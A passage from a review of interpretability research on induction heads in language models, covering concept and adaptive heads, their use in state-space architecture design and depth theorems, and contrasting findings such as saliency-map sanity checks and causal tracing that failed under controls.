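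Heads that raised the probability of a name's second token did not seem to be simply copying a list of tokens, because the largest effects were at least three times smaller when the researchers replaced the name with random tokens. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, though this was about ten times the effect of the next strongest. Because the effects on names were so small, the case for concept heads depends more on what else they do.

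Token heads and concept heads attend to different places. When a text repeats "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to assemble the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. The top heads of the two kinds overlapped little, though a few heads did both jobs.

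Feucht and colleagues tested what each kind of head contributes by giving the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second numbered list with the last entry missing. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the words in the first. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the concept heads impaired performance on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying nonsense tokens. Ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense tokens and left the other tasks largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do this.

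The two kinds of head were less cleanly separated in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also harmed the tasks that depend on meaning. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so the researchers suggest that its two kinds of head may still be partly fused.

Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it should have copied, turning "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a different expression that does the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person might read "canary" aloud as "parrot". They took the name "dual-route" from a theory of reading in which people can either sound out a word or recognise it whole.

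Their translation experiment shows most clearly that concept heads carry a word's meaning. The researchers ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then patched the outputs of the top 80 concept heads into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word. The two kinds of head overlap, since the strongest concept head in both Llama models was also the strongest function-vector head.

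Olsson and colleagues never removed the 2022 translation head, and these results fill that gap. The results also support the suggestion that earlier layers do much of the translation. The heads move a meaning that the model can express in any language, so later layers must still put it into the right language.

Concept heads are a distinct kind of head. Some scored up to 0.20 for attention to the next random token, so a search with the common cutoff of 0.3 would miss them. They should still be called induction heads, because they find an earlier match and copy what followed it, although they copy a word rather than a token. In the numbered lists, the match can even be literal, because the "10." before the missing answer also precedes the word to translate.

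Some concept heads may also develop from token-copying heads. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads were good at copying tokens before they became concept heads, much as Yin and Steinhardt found for function-vector heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

### Choosing between earlier matches

The standard test can't show how a head chooses between conflicting matches, because a random token that appears once in the original sequence has only one successor. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) created such conflicts by extending their experiment with *Richard III*. When they scrambled the third of the seven repetitions, two of the induction heads almost stopped attending to it.

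They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed the model each one three times in random order. The versions contained the same tokens in different orders, so a token could have a different successor in each. Most of the five heads they studied attended more to successors from the matching version. One head spread its attention over all the versions during the first three phrases and only later concentrated on the matching one. All five heads were in a single layer of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

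The longer follow-up study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, found the same preference in seven models from several families. It selected induction heads with the standard test and sorted them into adaptive heads, which came to favour the right context, and static heads, which didn't. The adaptive heads were in later layers. The difference also appeared in a sentence that mentioned San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ended with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally.

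To find out where the adaptive heads get their information, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the outputs of other heads. From some outputs, a classifier could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether the current block of tokens was the same as the previous block. One of the heads that produced these outputs looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When the researchers ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the text, but lost almost all of its preference for the right context.

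This is surprising, because removing a previous-token head should break induction altogether. Presumably other heads also supplied the previous token's identity. The removed head seems to have passed on information about earlier tokens too, since the vector it copied from each position could already contain that information. The researchers ran this ablation on one pair of heads, so it is unclear how common the arrangement is.

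Longer matches can account for much of this behaviour. In the scrambled phrases, two or three preceding tokens are often enough to identify the right version, so a head following a fixed rule can appear to "learn" because it has more text to match. Longer matches don't explain the San Antonio sentence, because neither earlier "San" follows "liked" and the useful clue is "Alamo". The model could take that clue from the prompt or from what it learned about Texas in training.

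These results also improve the description of the original heads, because every adaptive head had already passed the 2022 test. That test groups together heads that behave alike when there is one match but differently when there are several.

### Semantic induction heads

Ren, Guo and colleagues had earlier moved further from the original definition. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024), they looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word. A head might attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "nice", which describes the pen earlier in the sentence, or "writing", which is what the pen is for.

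The researchers took cases where a head attended to the first word of a related pair more than twice as strongly as to any other word, and calculated how much of the head's boost to earlier tokens went to the second word. In InternLM2-1.8B, this share was close to 0.3 in some heads for the links between subjects, verbs and objects. It stayed below 0.1 when they replaced the second word with an arbitrary token. They also found 5 to 15 heads for each of seven other relations, such as "part of" and "used for". The entities in these relations often consist of several tokens, so they replaced each entity with a single letter to make the same measure work.

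Ren and colleagues also tracked a 20-layer model as they trained it. In some heads, the share began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, at about the time the model began to answer few-shot tasks correctly. They inferred that semantic induction heads are crucial to in-context learning. But they didn't remove any of the heads to see whether few-shot accuracy fell, and many other things change early in training.

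The name fits poorly here because the definition doesn't require the current token to have appeared before, or the promoted word to have followed an earlier match. The heads may well represent grammar and meaning, but a head could meet the definition without doing induction in the original sense. It could also fail the repeated-token test, since random tokens have no grammatical relations.

### What "induction head" now refers to

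Other papers have widened the term. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) generalises it beyond heads that attend to the immediate next token, and adds "higher-order induction heads" that capture relations across few-shot examples. Feucht and colleagues regard the heads that another group calls "symbolic induction heads" as function-vector heads.

The meaning of "induction head" without an adjective has been more stable. In late 2026, Fedorchenko and Alumäe still identified induction heads by their prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens. Pouw and colleagues use the same kind of score but call it "a proxy for mechanistically identifying induction heads", acknowledging that it measures behaviour, not mechanism. When researchers use the unmodified term and report using this test, they mean much the same thing as Olsson and colleagues did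 in 2022.

With an adjective, as in "semantic induction head", the term "induction head" covers a family of heads, and each kind needs its own evidence. A reasonable definition requires the head to use a match with earlier text to find a position, then copy something from what followed it. Heads that use longer matches, heads that choose between contexts and concept heads all qualify. Semantic induction heads would qualify only if someone showed that they also depend on such a match.

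A result about one kind of induction head can easily be mistaken for a result about another. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning than token heads, and their summary of the work suggests this is one reason Yin and Steinhardt found token heads less important for few-shot tasks. If they are right, some form of induction does matter for few-shot learning, but the evidence would be about heads that the 2022 test was not designed to find.

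## Uses of the finding in other research

Many researchers use induction heads in work on other questions. Designers of new architectures test models on the task that induction heads perform, and theorists prove what a model needs to solve it. Developers of interpretability tools check whether their methods can find the heads, and cognitive scientists remove the heads to study how models recall lists.

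A paper can cite the finding without depending on it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a theoretical paper, opens by stating that it is "well known" that in-context learning emerges because of induction heads. The evidence is weaker than that, but the statement is only background, and none of the paper's theorems rely on it. The theorems do depend on the earlier work for their subject, which is how many layers and heads a transformer needs to perform induction.

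### Recall tasks in architecture design

Attention compares every pair of positions, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this with their fixed-size memory, but in 2022 they were worse at predicting language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason using two artificial tasks inspired by Olsson and colleagues' paper. In the "induction head" task, a special marker appears partway through a sequence and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In "associative recall", the sequence consists of letters, each followed by a digit, and ends with one of the letters again. After

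a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

the right answer is 2. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models in per cent. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space designs, and H3 was the new one.

| Model | Accuracy on the induction head task | Accuracy on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

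Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens in different places. They built H3 to have both. Like an attention head, it computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It then outputs

current query × memory of (previous token's key × current value)

In the example, the part of the layer that handles the letter "a" works as follows:

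1. At the 2, the previous token's key indicates an "a", so the product is not zero and 2 enters the memory.
2. At the next six tokens, the previous token is never "a", so nothing else enters and the memory keeps the 2.
3. At the final "a", the query matches and the layer outputs the 2.

Carrying each key forward by one position does the same thing as a previous-token head. The paper's appendix also explains how attention solves the task, and that construction is the two-head circuit from 2021.

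H3 also did better than S4D on real text, with a perplexity of 21.0 against 24.9. A transformer of similar size reached 20.6. Fu and colleagues motivated their tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues as arguing that the abilities tested account for most in-context learning, but the improvement on real text doesn't depend on whether that claim is true.

A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, showed that these tasks had been too easy. H3 had solved associative recall almost perfectly as an artificial task but still struggled with it in real text. They trained 17 language models and looked separately at tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the text, leaving out pairs common in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the alternatives. On these tokens, an H3 model had a perplexity of 6.75,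 compared with 2.16 for a somewhat smaller attention model. On all other tokens, the two were nearly equal, at 12.60 and 12.45.

Arora and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the design of the tests. Each sequence contained one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. In real text, a model may have to recall several things at once. When "Hakuna Matata means no worries" appears again, it must recall "Matata" after "Hakuna" and "worries" after "no", each from a different distance. The competing designs mixed tokens using filters that stay the same regardless of the text, which suits fixed distances better than varying ones. The researchers proposed a harder test with many questions per sequence. They also outperformed the transformer on real text by adding, in fewer than 10% of the layers, an operation that responds to repeated pairs.

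*Mamba* (2023), which introduced the state-space model of that name, used the induction task to test a mechanism that lets each token influence what the memory keeps. A two-layer Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still solved the task perfectly at about a million tokens. No other method worked beyond twice its training length, although the attention models could not be tested above 16,384 tokens because they ran out of memory.

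None of these designs strictly required the discovery of induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to 1969, and Mamba's mechanism also worked on a task with a separate history, copying selected tokens from among irrelevant ones. Adding the mechanism to an older state-space design raised accuracy on that task from 18.3% to 97.0%. Interpretability research gave designers a reason to think that recall mattered for language, and a working solution to imitate.

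By 2025, the induction heads task had become a routine test with harder variants. *Geometric SSM* (2025) replaces the single trigger token with a sequence of several, which is difficult for Mamba's selection mechanism because that mechanism depends only on the current token. However, the comparison tests the mechanism on its own, without the convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens in the full model. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses triggers and targets of one or two tokens, and notes that "induction heads" originally meant a type of attention head.

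The task also now differs from the original behaviour. In that paper, as in Fu and colleagues' first task, the trigger is the same in every sequence, so a model can learn during training what to look for. An induction head has to match whatever token recurs. Passing the fixed-trigger test shows that a model can remember what followed a known marker, which is only part of induction.

### Theorems about depth

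Theorists like the induction task because they can define it exactly and because it separates shallow transformers from deeper ones. *The Transformer Cookbook* includes it as a worked example, next to a transformer that recognises correctly matched brackets. It uses "induction head" to mean a whole transformer that performs the task.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Size here means the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the number of bits used to store each number. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and the number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of the length, so doubling the length adds only a constant number of bits.

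The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of bits, say 1 0 1 1, and Bob wants to know one of them, say the second. Together they write a sequence in which Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of the others, with another "?" at the end:

0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?

Induction on the final "?" gives 0, the bit Bob wanted. Suppose a one-layer transformer can do this. Each head's output at the final token is a weighted average over the sequence. Alice can calculate her bits' contribution without knowing where Bob put his "?", because no earlier layer has added information about neighbouring tokens to hers. She sends Bob a summary for each head, and he adds his own contribution to get the answer. The length of her message is proportional to the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision. But a message that lets Bob recover any bit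 he chooses must be at least as long as the list, so this product has to grow with the list. The argument uses only one trigger, "?", so a small one-layer transformer can't do even the fixed-trigger version of the task.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, made the task harder by chaining lookups. Take the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

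The final "a" last occurred before a "b", so ordinary induction predicts "b". A second hop starts from that "b" and finds the one before it, which was followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". They proved that a transformer with one head per layer can do *k* hops with

⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. So few layers are enough because hops can be combined. If every position already holds the result of two hops, one more lookup gives four.

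Small transformers trained on the task came close to this limit. Four-layer models handled up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the steps in the proof. The proof that transformers can't do the task with substantially fewer layers relies on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about parallel computing.

On a task with *k* hops, models that read one token at a time, including Mamba, need either at least *k* layers or a memory that grows with the length of the text. A single-hop task doesn't separate these models from transformers in this way. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that a state-space model can solve the single-hop task when the keyword has occurred exactly once before.

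Other proofs extend the task to matches of several tokens. Previous constructions needed either three layers or a separate head for each token of context. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that two layers with one head each are enough for matches of any length. It begins with a simpler version that has two heads in the first layer. One head combines the latest tokens into a single vector, weighting them in the ratio 1, 3, 9 and so on, from newest to oldest. For two tokens, "D A" becomes (A + 3D)/4 and "A D" becomes (D + 3A)/4, so the vector preserves their order. The other head does the same for the tokens just before each position, and the second layer looks for positions where the two vectors agree. This construction shows only that suitable parameters exist. The paper's proof that training can find them covers only one-token matches in a simplified model.

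Elhage and colleagues had observed that induction heads appear in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, which gave these theorists a fact about trained networks to explain and more reason to choose this particular task. The theorists could have proved similar limits without induction heads, since Sanford and colleagues had already used communication arguments on related tasks in 2023.

### Known answers for checking methods

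Induction heads are useful for testing new interpretability methods because they are one of the few cases where researchers already know what a method should find, at least in small models. Redwood Research used them to try out causal scrubbing, and Wang's map of connections between heads gained credibility by recovering known induction circuits. The same check exposed a weakness in Merullo and colleagues' method for finding composition.

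Researchers have used the same check on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One autoencoder, applied to the attention outputs of a two-layer model, produced a feature that was active when "board" was due to come next by induction. Most of this feature's activity came from a single head, which passed the repeated-token test. Researchers traced the feature further back to a previous-token head in the first layer, so they had recovered the known circuit by a different method. The autoencoder also showed that the induction head contributed to code-completion features unrelated to induction.

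To study induction with HeadVis, Anthropic's interactive tool for examining attention heads, Luger and colleagues first used the induction score to find candidate heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copied literally, while many in middle layers matched more loosely, for instance across languages or between family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

One head matched rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and promoted another line break. The researchers broke down its attention score and output into contributions from interpretable features. The largest contribution to the attention score came from a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In a literal induction head, the corresponding pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". Just as in literal copying,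 a feature for a line break at the attended position led the head to predict a line break.

This example also fits Olsson and colleagues' expectation that heads with looser matching use a more elaborate version of the same QK circuit, since only the matching is loose, not the copying. However, the example is a single head, and the breakdown covers one pair of positions.

Induction heads gave HeadVis's makers an easy case to try the tool on, though it could have been built without them. They call induction a "clean case", and the other heads they studied were harder. One head seemed to pick out whatever content was relevant to the answer, but they couldn't describe its behaviour precisely enough to test it. Another head was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, it attended more to the foreign city than to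 any of the others, but this pattern explained only part of what the head did on ordinary text. Success on induction shows that a tool can recover a simple mechanism, but it is weak evidence that the tool will work on heads like these.

### Comparing language models with human recall

In free-recall experiments, people see a list of words and then name as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall one of its neighbours next, most often the word that followed it and less often the word that preceded it. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in language models. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of every other word coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations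 between words, such as "blue" and "sky".

They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Five of the eight versions clearly favoured the word that had followed the repeated one but, unlike people, did not favour other nearby words. Both versions of Llama showed at most a slight preference for the following word, and the base version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word. Even the largest effect was small in absolute terms. The base version of Gemma gave the following word a probability of 7.1%, perhaps because one repeated word is little reason to expect the whole list again.

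The researchers then ranked the heads by induction score and removed the top 100. In base Qwen, this lowered the probability of the following word from 0.17% to 0.03%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.27%. In base Gemma, removing random heads lowered the probability nearly as much as removing induction heads, to 0.5% compared with 0.2%.

A second experiment tested recall more directly. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Llama and Qwen could do this reliably, but Mistral and Gemma could not. The table gives the probability that, after producing one letter, the model produced the next letter in the list.

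| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads did more damage than removing 50 random heads in all four models. Removing 100 heads did severe damage even when they were chosen at random, and in instruction-tuned Qwen the random removal did more damage than removing induction heads. A removal that large, about a tenth of Llama's heads, probably disrupts a model too much for the comparison to be informative.

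Bajaj and colleagues also report surprisingly high scores. They define a head's score as its average attention to the correct token, and their means across heads range from 0.26 to 0.54, whereas other studies find that only a small minority of heads score so highly. The researchers may have rescaled the scores, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Removing 50 heads had a large effect, which suggests that the ranking did identify heads that matter for copying.

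This study depends on the earlier work on induction heads more than most studies do. Without it, the researchers could still have compared models with people, but they would have had no score for choosing which heads to remove. Their explanation of why the models prefer the following word also comes directly from the definition of an induction head. By contrast, the paper's first sentence cites Olsson and colleagues, among many others, for the general point that language models can adapt to a prompt, and any of the other citations would have supported that point equally well.

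## Contrast cases: findings that failed under controls

Comparing induction heads with findings that started out equally promising helps show what was unusual about them. A useful comparison is a finding that made a specific claim about how networks work, was widely taken up early on, and later faced a test relevant to that claim. A vague claim can't fail a test, an obscure one may lack follow-up only because few people heard of it, and an untested one may have been dropped because it went out of fashion.

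Some findings that meet these conditions held up but led to little work outside their original setting. Four others did badly when researchers tried a fairly obvious control: class-selective neurons, saliency maps, single-neuron concepts in the language model BERT, and the idea that facts are stored in particular places in a network.

### Whether most findings fail to compound

Later work may never build on most interpretability findings, but one success and several failures don't establish that, and nobody appears to have published a count.

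Biderman and colleagues come closest to making the case by contrasting the success of induction heads with the failure of class-selective neurons, but they give examples rather than figures. Their paper also argues for more research on training, so they had reason to pick examples in which studying training was decisive.

Two broad reviews don't establish how often findings fail either. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the field has a long way to go towards most of its goals, such as monitoring models for dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will act in new situations, but those goals could remain far off even if findings accumulated steadily. Barez and colleagues colour-code works in their map of the field by whether they are formally published, not by whether anyone has replicated them. They also cite several recent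 calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims, which show that researchers are dissatisfied but don't give a failure rate.

The four cases can show how prominent findings fail, but not how often. Measuring the failure rate would require a list of findings chosen in advance, a rule for what counts as building on one, and a way to include unpublished failed replications. The cases also aren't a random sample, since Biderman and colleagues already use three of them as warnings.

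### Class-selective neurons

A neuron in an image classifier is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one category of image than to the rest. Such neurons appear even in a network's early and middle layers. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe how widely researchers came to interpret selective neurons as detectors, each for one kind of thing. They single out two influential studies from 2017. One reported a neuron in a language model that tracked sentiment, and the other linked visual features to individual neurons in an image classifier.

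They measured selectivity with an index:

selectivity = (average response to the favourite class − average response to the others) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron scores 0 if it responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron that averages 0.9 on the class it responds to most and 0.3 across the others scores 0.5.

Earlier researchers had removed selective neurons from trained networks and got conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos argued that this method, ablation, couldn't settle the question because it handles redundant parts poorly and can't show whether a network needs to *learn* selectivity in the first place. They instead added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss and trained 20 networks at each penalty strength.

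| Network and images | Cut in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 20-fold | Down about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | Down 0.5% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | Down about 1% |

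When they rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy fell even at the weakest setting.

A network could in principle remain selective despite the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. In most of the network, the penalty had therefore reduced selectivity rather than just moving it.

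Biderman and colleagues summarise the result as showing that selective neurons "damage model performance". That fits ResNet18, but reducing selectivity did not improve the other two networks. The result also doesn't show that individual neurons are meaningless. A neuron that responded to fur would help to recognise many animals and so would have a low score, and Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that their selectivity index underrates such neurons. They also cite evidence that neurons tuned to edge orientation matter. Their experiments covered only image classifiers.

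*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined why networks learn class selectivity if they don't need it. The study used ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the full ImageNet collection. Leavitt and Morcos were co-authors, so this was not an independent check. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell back over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but the same penalty did little harm if it began after one epoch or later.

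Removing selective neurons from these layers did more damage early in training than late, but never as much as removing random ones. In the last group of layers, which have to produce a class, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons elsewhere in a trained network are mostly left over from early training. They suggested that later layers at first rely on class-selective features in earlier ones as a shortcut, but described this as speculation.

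The closest equivalent for induction heads is Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX experiment. The HAPAX model lost much of its ability to copy, whereas image classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy without class selectivity.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. There are many methods for drawing these maps, which were popular by 2018. Researchers often considered how convincing the pictures looked when designing new methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

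The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. Suppose a model has two pixels and computes

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient is then (*w*₁, *w*₂), so the map shows only what the model has learned. Other methods alter the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Another method multiplies the gradient by the image, and integrated gradients does something similar after adding up the gradients for scaled versions of the image.

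Adebayo and colleagues used two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so a map that explained how a network recognises images should have looked very different.

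Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps showed no change however many layers the researchers randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data.

After the top layers were randomized, integrated gradients ranked the pixels from most negative to most positive in an order unrelated to the original. But the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks of layers were randomized. The outline remained largely because the method multiplies by the image. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible.

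*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized these tests, showing that their outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation did this, and its maps also differed visibly from those of a random network. Plain gradients passed as well, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned, at least when an image contains more than one object to highlight. The original result still means that nobody can tell from an attractive map of an ordinary photograph whether the network has learned anything.

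Researchers have built on the test more than on many of the maps it was meant to check, by reusing it, correcting it and applying it in new areas. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects as well as naming them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it on a new kind of image classifier, and took low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The test can't establish this, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that sparse autoencoders also give plausible interpretations of untrained networks, the same weakness the test exposed in some saliency maps.

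For induction heads, snapshots from early in training serve as a similar control. Their prefix-matching scores are still low, so the test distinguishes a trained network from one that has barely begun to learn.

### Single-neuron concepts in BERT

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron in a language model represents by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They first used questions from Quora. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles.

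They then kept the model the same and changed the text. The neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Its top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To measure how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing which sets were random. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the ten that most activated a random direction (a weighted combination of the layer's 768 neurons, with random weights), and the rest contained ten random sentences.

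| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit. The patterns also depended on the dataset, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

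The layout of BERT's representations offers a simpler explanation for the patterns in neuron 221 than the neuron having several meanings. BERT places similar sentences close together, and sentences from the four datasets fall in largely separate regions. The ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and to share a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues also suspected that annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there, because some annotators reported far more patterns than others. Neuron 221 could still have several meanings, since many neurons respond to unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

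The illusion did not depend on a few outlying sentences. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of the places in the top tens, but the illusion persisted without them.

Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In any one dataset, this held for 23–30% of the combinations of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9%, though that is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets. The words involved most often were common ones such as "can" and "is", so the surviving directions are much less striking than a neuron for song titles. All of this concerns BERT's last layer, apart from an informal look at two earlier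 layers.

Biderman and colleagues now recommend changing the data as a general test. They argue that someone who has found a real mechanism should be able to predict how the model will respond to the change. Induction heads passed a demanding version of this test in Fedorchenko and Alumäe's speech recognisers, where heads identified on random text behaved on audio as their definition predicts.

### Stored facts

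In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model's MLP layers store facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, in "knowledge neurons". When they set the relevant neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell and other tokens were largely unaffected. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) treats their proposal as an ambitious reading of the evidence, because a neuron can capture a simple pattern without storing knowledge. Zeroing a neuron that had only learned to promote "Ottawa" after certain words would produce the same result.

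Meng and colleagues refined the idea in the same year with a method called causal tracing. On the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but restore the original output of a few neighbouring layers at one token, and see how much of the probability returns.

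If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, it would have recovered half of what the noise removed. On average, restoring fairly early MLP layers had the largest effects. Meng and colleagues therefore chose those layers for ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

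Researchers commonly checked a claimed location by intervening on it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) list more than a dozen studies that did this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and point out that the check doesn't show whether intervening elsewhere would have worked just as well.

They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact, they traced its location and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

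(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Many facts appeared to be outside layers 4–9, where the editing methods were usually applied. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing found the fact, but the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

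ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than ROME's failure at the last layer. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation in success for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by testing other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit imitated it by making the model give the right answer to a noised prompt. In any case, ROME's success at almost every layer is enough to undermine the original inference, because it means that success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there.

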